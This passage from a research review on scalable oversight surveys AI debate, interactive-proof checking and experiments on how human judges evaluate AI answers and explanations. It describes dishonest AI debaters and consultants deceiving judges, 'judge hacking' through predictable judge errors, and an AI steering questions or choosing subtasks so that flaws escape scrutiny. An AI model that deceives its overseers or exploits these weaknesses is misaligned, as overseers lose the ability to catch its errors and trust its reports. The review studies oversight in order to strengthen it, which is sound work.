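These theorems assume that the judge answers the small questions correctly. But a person may get them wrong in ways that a debater can predict. Irving and colleagues raised the problem of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have no way to rebut it using premises the judge accepts.

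Kenton and colleagues saw a related failure when they read 12 debates on logic puzzles in which their strongest AI judge had chosen the wrong side. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, and the honest debater often pointed out the key flaw. Refuting a lie was easy enough in those debates, but it did not help because the judge failed to recognise the refutation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people tended to judge better when they relied on physical evidence, although the samples were small.

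Judge hacking means deliberately exploiting a judge's errors. In a 2026 analysis described by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest juries of diverse people as a remedy. This builds on a proposal by Irving and colleagues to use majority votes, give better judges more weight and teach people to judge.

When judges decide by majority vote, their diversity matters more than their number. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of seven is right 71% of the time. If all seven think alike, the majority is right no more often than a single judge. Diversity helps against a debater's trick only if the trick fails on most of the judges. If the trick leaves every judge right only 40% of the time, a majority of seven is right just 29% of the time, even with independent errors.

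Carro and colleagues tested the idea with panels of AI judges. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve its final accuracy. Discussion after the debate raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64% but did not improve the accuracy of panels built from a single model. The mixed panels combined different models with different assigned personalities, so we can't tell from this experiment which kind of diversity helped.

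### Judging as a series of checks

Another approach removes the second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a single AI must convince an efficient checking program that consults people only occasionally. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* puts a fallible person in charge of the checking, which is closer to what most overseers do.

The model borrows from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust. The AI makes a claim, which stays fixed. In each round, the person asks for some detail and checks it. One failed check is enough to reject the claim. The person accepts the claim only after it passes enough checks, and rejects it if time runs out first.

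Two rates determine how much a passed check is worth. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out properly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out properly. A false claim is sure to fail only if the person makes no mistake and the check also exposes the problem, which happens with a probability of at least *c*(1 − *q*). Therefore

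chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The model pessimistically assumes that a botched check might always pass a false claim. For true claims, a third rate, *r*, is the lowest chance that an honest AI supplies the details the person needs. A true claim passes a round with a probability of at least *r*·*c*, since the AI has to supply those details and the person has to check them correctly.

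Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, to get a third, *C*. A person can check this without redoing the multiplication. They draw a random list of zeros and ones, multiply it by *B*, multiply the result by *A*, and compare the outcome with *C* times the original list. If *C* is wrong, at least half of all possible lists produce a mismatch, so *q* is 0.5. Let *c* and *r* both be 0.99. A false claim then has at most a 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 50.5% chance of passing one check, and a true claim has at least a 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.0% chance. Over several rounds, these probabilities multiply.

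| Checks required | A false claim is accepted at most | A true claim is accepted at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 25.5% | 96.1% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 88.6% |

A review must have exactly five checks to guarantee that the person accepts at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Four checks let through too many false claims, and six give a true claim too many chances to fail.

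The result is sensitive to the person's skill. If *c* falls to 0.9, the person needs six checks to keep false acceptances below 5%, and the guarantee for true claims drops to about 50%. The model therefore predicts that novices can judge well if each check is easy for them, but that longer questioning will not make up for frequent mistakes on those checks.

The rates can be multiplied if each limit holds in every round, whatever has happened before and whatever the AI says, so the proof does not need to assume that the rounds are independent. The 50.5% limit must still apply to the fifth check after the AI has seen the first four. It does in the multiplication example because the tables are fixed and the person draws a new random list each time.

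In an ordinary conversation, the AI's answers influence what the person asks next, so a clever AI could steer the questions away from the flaw. The model therefore sets, before each round, the probability that the person will use a random check instead of a follow-up question. Follow-ups can help the person understand, but only the random checks count toward the guarantee.

The limit on the person's mistakes, *c*, is harder to justify. It has to hold for the particular person doing the check, even when they are tired and even when the AI presents accurate details in a confusing way, so an average success rate is not enough. Nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably enough.

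Splitting a task into small checks doesn't always help either. With one set of assumptions about mental effort, five random checks met both targets, while doing the whole multiplication at once would have let through up to 6.2% of false claims. When the researchers halved the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, it met both targets too.

Random checks also work poorly when an error could be in any of many places. A conference schedule might have to satisfy 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If it breaks only one of them, a random check has a 1 in 100 chance of picking that one. With *c* at 0.9, the schedule would have to pass 332 random checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad one below 5%. Checking the whole list once would be quicker. An obfuscated argument poses a similar problem, but the judge may be unable to check the items at all.

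Most conversations with a chatbot offer no known *q*. A judge who asks why *klaku* means "cry" receives another explanation, which may also be false. Looking the word up in a dictionary is a real check, but it only shows whether the AI agrees with the dictionary.

### How checking could teach the judge

In the interactive-proof model, the judge's knowledge stays fixed during a review. Trattner's Verification Learning Theory (2026) deals with how that knowledge might grow over many cases. In its setting, a person decides whether some evidence supports a claim after seeing an AI's verdict. A separate, reliable source then gives the right answer and explains the rule behind it.

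Suppose the claim is that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, and the only evidence is a trial on trained athletes. The AI correctly says the evidence is insufficient. If the person only has to give a verdict, they can repeat the AI's. Trattner calls such a task copyable. In a check-requiring task, the person might have to say which change to the trial would alter the verdict: recruiting people who rarely exercise, or running it for ten weeks instead of eight. The AI's verdict does not contain the answer, so the person has to consider whether the trial studied the right people.

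The theory first describes how reliable the AI seems. People start from what they have heard about its accuracy and adjust as they see its verdicts turn out right or wrong:

perceived reliability = (weight × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) / (weight + verdicts seen)

The weight is the number of observed verdicts that the original statement counts as. If someone hears that an AI is right 80% of the time, gives this a weight of 10, and then sees 20 correct verdicts, the AI's perceived reliability is (10 × 0.8 + 20) / (10 + 20) = 28/30, or about 0.93. For someone who gave the statement a weight of 30, it would be 0.88.

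When a person can simply copy the AI's answer, the chance that they check the evidence falls as the AI seems more reliable and as checking takes more effort, and rises with their confidence in their own judgment. When the task can't be done without checking, the chance is 100%, provided that they seriously try to answer.

Each check a person makes strengthens their grasp of the rule by one unit, even if they reach the wrong answer, because the explanation then corrects it. Reading the explanation without checking first adds only a fraction of a unit. What people learn fades, but more slowly if they spread out their practice.

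It follows that people can learn more from an AI known to make mistakes than from one that is always right, because they check it more. This advantage should disappear when the task requires checking, since everyone then makes the same checks whatever they think of the AI.

The table illustrates this for eight practice claims about one rule, assuming people forget nothing. The shares of claims checked are averages from Trattner's simulations. The last two columns show how much people learn if reading alone teaches them 0.2 or 0.9 times as much as checking.

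| Practice | Claims checked | Units learned, reading worth 0.2 | Units learned, reading worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyable task, AI always right | 16% | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| Copyable task, AI sometimes wrong | 57% | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| Check-requiring task, either AI | 100% | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Trattner has simulated the theory but not tested it on people. In the simulations, which kept the value of reading at or below 0.3, practice with an AI that sometimes erred typically raised accuracy 90 days later by 3.6 percentage points. Telling people that a flawless AI made mistakes raised it by 2.4 points, and requiring the check raised it by 5.8. These figures depend on assumed values. On tasks that required a check, it made no difference which of the two AIs people practiced with, because the theory gives every check the same value.

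That assumption could easily be wrong. Doubt might also make people check more carefully or pay more attention to the explanation, in which case a fallible AI would teach more even when everyone has to check. The difference might be hard to detect. When Trattner let doubt double the value of each check and explanation, the difference was typically only 1.1 points, and ruling out a difference of 2 points would take about 530 people per condition. Experimenters would also have to separate learning from a greater readiness to reject claims.

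The theory is weakest for novices, who learn well from reading worked solutions. Reading an explanation may teach them nearly as much as doing a check. The last column of the table shows this case, and the three kinds of practice hardly differ there. When Trattner set the value of reading at 0.6, the benefit of a fallible AI shrank to half a point. Novices may also know too little to attempt the check.

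The theory does not cover everyday oversight, where an AI's errors may go unnoticed. The updating formula suggests why unnoticed errors matter. If four of the 20 verdicts are wrong and the judge finds out, the AI's perceived reliability stays at 0.80. If the judge mistakes those four for correct verdicts, perceived reliability rises to 0.93, as it would for an AI that had made no mistakes, and the judge has less reason to check the next verdict.

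## Experiments in which judges see an AI's answer and its explanation

People who oversee an AI often just read its answer, sometimes with an explanation, and decide whether to accept it. Researchers have varied what these judges see and what they can check. These changes often have little effect on overall accuracy but can greatly affect the share of the AI's mistakes that judges catch.

### An early success and a second look at it

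In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues had non-experts chat with a language model before answering hard multiple-choice questions. This design is called sandwiching, because the judges know less than the AI but experts have supplied the right answers. The non-experts did better than the model alone and better than people without it. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts had helped.

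Recchia and colleagues suspected that judges in this experiment had answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On the factual questions, which came from an exam set called MMLU, judges averaged 4.5 conversation turns when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. They were most accurate when they had not talked to the model at all. The pattern was the same when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. But hard questions may also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that cross-examining the model was useless.

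Prior knowledge also can't explain why judges did well in the other half of the experiment, which used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. The judges were unlikely to know the answers in advance, and they had only five minutes, too little time to read the story. The length of the conversation made no significant difference. It is still not known why they did well.

Such gains are not typical of people working with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The pair tended to outperform both partners when the person was stronger, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Pairs showed losses on decision tasks and gains on content creation. Judging an AI's answer is a decision task, and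 scalable oversight concerns AIs stronger than their judges, so both patterns are unfavourable for oversight. However, the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, did not show the average loss.

### Questioning the AI and searching the web

Recchia and colleagues ran their own experiments with questions that few participants could answer from memory. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. The model had already answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants also received the cross-examination tips from the 2022 study. Recchia and colleagues report that participants scored 71% overall, significantly below the model's 75%.

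Talking to the model raised the probability that judges gave its original answer from about 53% to 81%. The increase was smaller when that answer was wrong, which suggests that some judges noticed warning signs. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which the judge reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the judge drew out contradictions, combined information from several lines of questioning, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose false beliefs are consistent, or one that deceives competently.

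The judges who had first read arguments for both answers moved less toward the model's original answer. They caught more of its mistakes and did not do measurably worse when it was right. Their overall score was four points higher, but the difference was not significant. The model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 16-point gain on those questions would have raised the overall score by only four points.

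These judges spent about seven minutes on each question and had no independent source. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers based in Britain judged 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so a judge who accepted every answer would have scored 75%. Judges with AI-written research hints scored 73%, and those without scored 74%.

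The research also made judges more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer said there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Finding no objection to an answer is evidence that it is right only to the extent that the search would have exposed a wrong answer. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. A judge who finds nothing should then be about 79% confident in the answer, and a judge who finds an error should have no confidence in it. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 63%, but in the experiment it rose. Some of the rise could be reasonable if judges had initially trusted the AI less than its record justified, but Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias,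 the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

Subject experts reviewed the 12 questions that the AI got wrong and thought only 39% of the hints were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Among hints the AI had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. A judge who followed all six hints for a question would have spent much of the time on ones that could not expose the mistake.

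The first 67 participants did slightly but significantly worse with hints than without them (72% against 74%). The 39 who joined later showed no such difference. By then, Recchia and colleagues had revised the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Either change might explain the improvement, as might chance.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

The freelancers had to find their own evidence, but in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, an AI searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different people, with about 70 raters in each of ten groups. The table compares the main displays against no assistance, on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident.

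| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Search results and quotations | More accurate (79.3% against 71.3%) | No clear difference (64.0% against 61.5%) |
| Verdict | More accurate | No significant difference |
| Verdict and confidence score | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate (86% against 71.3%) | Less accurate |
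| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Showing raters the AI's verdict did significant harm only when it came with reasoning or a confidence score, even though the instructions warned that the verdict could be wrong. Quotations were the only aid that significantly improved accuracy when the AI was right and showed no sign of lowering it when the AI was wrong. One reason may be that an AI can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate quotations, while a person who sees only the quotations may draw the right one.

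Jain and colleagues then accepted the AI's verdict where its confidence score was high and used the majority vote of raters who saw quotations for the rest. This combination was 91.3% accurate across all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the same combination when the raters had no help. People thus improved on an AI that was more accurate than they were overall, but this required a confidence score that could pick out the sentences on which they were better.

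Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared source passages with written explanations. They asked 162 people to check 15 answers that an AI had extracted from three news articles about wildlife conservation. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong on purpose. One group could read the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, and a third saw only an AI-written explanation of the answer.

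| What judges had | Seconds per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 74% | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 81% | 83.1% |
| Explanation | 25 | 98% | 41% | 80.8% |

The acceptance and detection rates are estimates calculated from the study's average accuracy, overall acceptance rate and 30% share of wrong answers. The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, but judges with explanations missed more than half of the errors. They were as confident as the other groups and reported more trust in the AI that produced the answers.

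If the same rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, judges with explanations would be about 92% accurate and those with the full article about 89%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the display with which judges miss the most errors.

The harm occurred mostly with answers that were lists or summaries. For single facts, such as where a study took place, the kind of support did not significantly affect accuracy. The researchers had told the explaining AI to justify each answer, and it usually did so even when the answer was wrong. A more neutral explanation might have done less harm.

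*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations when judges could open the evidence with one click. The 208 participants saw eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict, the AI's level of certainty and two source documents. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

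People used the AI's wrong verdicts 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 36% with neither. The differences were not significant, so explanations did not clearly increase overreliance when people could easily consult the evidence. They did reduce how much people read. 83% of participants without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55 to 57% of those with one. Even the lower figures are high compared with earlier studies where the AI merely linked to sources. Warren and colleagues note that only 10 to 28% of people in those studies clicked on them.

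### Arguments for and against each option

Giving judges arguments for and against several answers is another way to avoid pushing them toward one. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a mock social network and choose the law that each post broke. A third worked without AI, a third saw one recommended law with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several laws. Everyone with AI help had one case where the AI favoured the right law and one where it favoured a wrong one.

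When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of people who saw arguments for and against chose the right law, compared with 46.0% of those who saw a single recommendation. When the AI was right, 82.0% of people with the arguments and 86.7% of those with a recommendation chose correctly, which was not a significant difference. People with the arguments took a median of 236 seconds per decision, compared with 204 for those with a recommendation. The arguments helped most when the wrong law was a plausible alternative to the right one. When the wrong law was plainly irrelevant, people with a single recommendation often noticed the mistake too.

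Two details limit this result. In the group that saw arguments on both sides, the AI erred by giving stronger arguments for the wrong law, and some of the other laws had only minimal or placeholder text. Judges might do worse against an AI that argued skilfully for a wrong option. People also had to justify their choice in writing, and although those who saw both sides chose the right law more often, their justifications were no better than those of the other groups.

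Jain and colleagues compared two opposing outputs with no assistance and found no gain. Sekwenz and colleagues, like Recchia and colleagues in their first experiment, compared two-sided arguments with an AI that mainly backed one answer. These seemingly conflicting results all make sense if an opposing argument mostly offsets the influence of the original one. Judges would then do about as well as they would alone, and better than they would after seeing only an argument for a wrong answer.

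Offering two answers alone may not have this effect. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. The gain came mainly on questions the AI got right, and people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

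Xu and colleagues also had the AI split each question into about nine subtasks, answer them, and pass the ones it was unsure of to a person. The AI then combined the results into a final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories, by 18 points on a set of very hard academic questions and by 10 points on questions that required web searches. It fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. The 122 questions came from eight datasets, so each figure is based on only a few questions.

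Delegation did not improve results on any of the three deception tests. The AI had split the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, into subtasks, and none of them asked whether the speaker was acting suspiciously. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because an AI that chooses the subtasks also chooses which questions the judge is not asked.

### Which flaws people notice in an AI's reasoning

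Some AI systems show their reasoning step by step, which ought to give judges more to check. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people one piece of reasoning each about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers took reasoning they had verified as sound and removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail.

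People flagged an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound texts. Contradictions and invented details appear in the text, but readers can notice a missing step only if they know it belongs there. Some may also have thought the step too obvious to mention. Missing steps, the errors people were worst at finding, were also the most common flaw when the researchers examined reasoning from six AI models.

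Tone also affected how often people flagged errors. They did so 50% of the time when the reasoning contained words such as "perhaps", but 41% when it contained words such as "definitely". Confident wording may have made people less willing to flag anything, as well as less likely to notice real flaws. People who missed a flaw trusted the AI about as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

The format of the reasoning can also affect how well people find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 volunteers from university classes the same arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats. Some solutions contained one planted error. With plain step-by-step text, people located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the error-free solutions. With a format that presented a plan and then carried it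 out, they located only 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%, yet more people preferred this format than any other.

Participants were also poor judges of which format helped them find mistakes. They most often chose the format that split the problem into smaller subproblems as best for critical evaluation, but it produced the most false alarms, at 20.8%. The exact rates are uncertain because the study had 50 participants, but the results give developers a reason to measure detection instead of asking users which explanation they like.

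Detection was much higher with plain text in this study than in the one by Park and colleagues. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Readers could check a calculation or a premise against the problem, but they had no comparable way to check a moral judgment.

### When checking is worth the effort

Accepting an answer takes almost no effort, so checking has to compete with doing nothing. A judge who weighs costs and benefits will check only if

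effort of checking < chance the AI is wrong × chance the check exposes the error × cost of accepting a wrong answer

Suppose accepting a wrong answer would cost the judge $10, the AI is wrong 25% of the time, and a check catches 80% of its errors. The check is then worth up to $2 of effort (0.25 × 0.8 × $10). If a fluent explanation convinces the judge that the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, the same check seems worth just 40 cents.

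An explanation can therefore help by making a check easier or more likely to expose an error, but it can do harm by making the check seem unnecessary. With the retrieved paragraphs in Irons and colleagues' study, people did not have to search an article, but they still had to make the comparison themselves. The written explanations saved even more time because many people accepted the conclusion without being able to test it. Recchia and colleagues' research hints gave judges more to do, and most were unlikely to lead them to the error.

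Lim and colleagues cite earlier research that supports both parts of this account. Fok and Weld (2024) argued that explanations help only when people can use them to verify an answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people verify only when it takes little enough effort. In Warren and colleagues' study, people who trusted the AI more also used the evidence less, but the correlation was weak. None of these experiments varied effort and perceived reliability separately, so the account remains an interpretation of results from quite different tasks.

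One practical test of an explanation is whether it makes the answer easier to check, by letting the judge compare a claim with a quotation, a calculation or a rule from an independent source. If the judge can only ask whether the explanation sounds right, it mainly makes the answer easier to trust.

### Experts, practice and longer use

People with more knowledge should find it easier to check an AI's answers, but they may also reject good advice. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Both groups judged whether tutors' messages to students were effective praise. The AI's suggestions came from GPT-4, and the researchers arranged for 80% of them to be right.

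The tutors scored lower overall than the people recruited online (71.2% versus 74.7%) because they more often overrode the AI's correct suggestions. On cases where the AI was wrong, the online group chose the wrong answer about 80% of the time, averaged over the four kinds of AI display, up from 54% without AI. The tutors did so about 70% of the time, up from 52%. Written reasons increased overreliance, while highlighting the relevant words in the message did not. Both kinds of explanation made people slower, and neither significantly improved accuracy.

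This is weak evidence about true expertise because, without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the online group. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39.

Jain and colleagues found a clearer effect of skill when they returned to their pool of raters after many had practised. The raters' unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence score, now made raters significantly less accurate than they were alone. This resembles expertise reversal, but practice was not randomly assigned, and less accurate raters may have been less likely to come back.

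A single session would have missed this change, and most of the other experiments lasted only one session. Park and colleagues' participants judged one text each, and Irons and colleagues' judged 15 answers. Such studies are too short for participants to see an AI give hundreds of good answers in a row and gradually stop checking them. The AI in these experiments is also commonly wrong 20 to 50% of the time, which may keep people more alert than an error rate of one in a hundred would. Recchia and colleagues' second experiment lasted weeks, but both groups in its main comparison saw the AI's answers, so it cannot show whether working with those answers left people better or worse at judging without them.

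## Experiments in which people judge debates

Experiments with human judges mostly favour debate over consultancy. It is less clear how much debate helps compared with judging alone, because the gain depends heavily on what the judges could not see or wrongly believed at the start.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

The first results were discouraging. According to Carro and colleagues, Alicia Parrish and her co-authors reported in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long stories from the QuALITY collection.

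In a later study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Only the debaters, who stood in for future AI systems, could read the whole science-fiction story. The judge saw the question, two possible answers, the arguments and any short passages the debaters quoted. The software marked genuine quotations, so debaters could not pass off invented ones as real. Judges could ask questions and end the session whenever they liked, but each extra round slightly lowered their score.

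Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. They also needed fewer rounds to decide in debates (2.7, compared with 4.0 in consultancies). But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

One reason was that GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges chose the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 was a consultant for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. The benefit of adding an opponent therefore depends partly on how well a lone consultant can deceive the judge.

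*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found an advantage for debate when the debaters were AIs. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a model to pick the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. The researchers had trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their verdicts best.

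Judges scored 28 points higher with debate than alone, and 18 points higher with a single consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Much of the gain from debate came from having any informant who could quote the story.

### Why finding the right quotation matters so much

Suppose a judge must decide why a character left a spaceship. On one page the character tells a friend that she volunteered, and on another the captain orders her off. A dishonest consultant quotes only the first page. The judge does not know the second page exists, so she cannot ask for it, but in a debate the opponent would quote it.

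This seems to be much of what happened in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. In 52% of the human consultancies where the judge reached the wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Debaters revealed less of the story than consultants (3.5% compared with 5.8%), but judges learned more from what the debaters revealed.

Some oversight tasks have the same structure. For example, an AI may have read a thousand-page contract that its supervisor has no time to read, and a second AI could quote a clause that the first one left out. This works because the supervisor can trust the quotation. But a quotation cannot settle some disputes, such as whether a statistical method suits the data.

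The judges in these experiments also weren't given the story, though they could have understood it. People who read the whole text can answer about nine in ten of the questions. Kenton and colleagues argue that this limits what hidden-text experiments can show, since a very advanced AI would probably also surpass its judge in reasoning and general knowledge. A judge who hasn't read the text may need a quotation from it, while a judge who knows less or reasons less well than the AI may need an argument they can understand.

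Even with a trustworthy text, judges made mistakes that better debaters could not have prevented. In 38% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 33%, including some of the same debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to respond. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, a problem that more skilled debaters might fix.

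### Judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 as their subject because people already have opinions about it, unlike an obscure story. They recruited 34 judges who accepted the scientific mainstream on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. GPT-4o served as the debaters and the consultant, and it could cite reference sources. Judges questioned it over three rounds.

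Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The final gap of 10 points was statistically significant overall, but it came mostly from the mainstream judges, who ended at 71% with debate and 56% with consultancy. The sceptics ended at 69% with debate and 64% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

The averages for consultancy hide two large and opposite effects. Combining the reported results by whether the consultant was right gives the following rates:

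| Consultant's position | Right before the session | Right after the session |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 84% |
| Incorrect | 61% | 37% |

Judges' accuracy rose 22 points with a truthful consultant and fell 24 points with an untruthful one. Because the consultant was truthful half the time, these effects nearly cancelled out on average, which hid how persuasive it was. If these rates also held for an AI that chose its own answers, judges would be more accurate with that AI alone than with the debate, provided the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. However, they would still catch only 37% of its mistakes. Judges who saw a debate rejected the false side 70% of the time, so debate could be the better safeguard even where it gives lower overall accuracy.

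Debate's main advantage was that it helped judges keep right answers. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Debate was not clearly better at correcting judges who were confident and wrong. Of those who began with more than 70% confidence in a wrong answer, 33% changed their minds after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that was not significant.

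Rahman and colleagues also measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the outcome. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always reporting 50% would therefore have improved their score after consultancies and worsened it only slightly after debates. Mainstream judges who were wrong before and after the session became 20 points more confident with a consultant and 10 points more confident with a debate. Judges remained overconfident in both formats, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

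### Judges with false beliefs about technology

Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 507 people, and did not give the debaters a hidden text. The questions were about developments such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and 3D-printed organs. Each judge first answered a broad question, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers aimed for roughly equal numbers of judges who got this right and wrong. Each judge then chose between two more specific statements. In the aircraft example, these were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that it only funded research and then gave up.

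Each judge either read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy acting as a consultant. Of the 92 judges who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 38 (41.3%) were right before and 53 (57.6%) were right after. Of the 80 who questioned a consultant, 41 were right before and 39 were right after, but this group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on the 100-point scale.

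The table lists these results alongside those of the earlier experiments. The first figure in each pair is accuracy before the session or without any aid.

| Experiment | Debaters | With debate | With consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, hidden story | People | About 50% → 84% | About 50% → 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, hidden story | GPT-4 | About 50% → 78% | About 50% → 80% |
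| Khan and colleagues, hidden story | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | GPT-4o | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, technology | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

Debate beat consultancy in four of the five comparisons, but the gains were much larger when debaters could quote a story hidden from the judge. The experiments also differed in their questions and judges, so the hidden story may not be the only reason for the larger gains. Still, these results give no reason to expect 88% accuracy from debates in which the judge cannot check the evidence.

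### How much of the gain came from the debate

The judges in the technology debates began below 50% largely because the researchers wrote each false statement to fit the false answer to the broad question. People who thought supersonic aircraft did not exist were drawn to the statement that the United States had only researched them. Only 20% of judges who were wrong about the broad question chose the right specific statement at first.

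People who start below chance can improve just by becoming unsure. If the debate had merely confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would have risen from 41% to about 50%, which is more than half of the 16-point gain.

Confusion does not seem to explain all of the changed answers. Of the 54 judges who were wrong at first, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right at first (11%) switched to the wrong one. If judges had changed their answers at random, these shares would have been about equal, so the debates seem to have moved judges toward the right answer.

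The debates did not change the judges' views very much. The judges' final answers were right in 53 of 92 cases, which is not clearly better than chance. Among judges who began with a false broad belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the wrong statement.

The results also don't establish that debate was better than consultancy, even though the debate group made a significant gain and the consultancy group made none. The consultancy group began ten points higher, partly because 60% of its members had the right broad belief, compared with 51% in the debate group. The debate group's final score was about nine points higher, but with groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate.

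Neither this experiment nor the one on COVID-19 had a group that answered twice with no aid in between. People may change an answer just because they are asked again or have had more time to think. A better comparison would give another group the same facts in a neutral summary. If that group did as well as the people who saw the debate, the improvement would be due to the facts rather than the argument between the debaters.

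Carro and colleagues also made lying harder than it might be in practice by requiring each debater's arguments to be consistent with its broad belief, whether true or false. In the aircraft example, the dishonest debater had to claim that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic airliner, while its opponent could point to Concorde. An AI that chose its own lie could admit that Concorde existed and misstate only the details of the ban, which a judge might find much harder to detect.

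### When confident judges are more accurate

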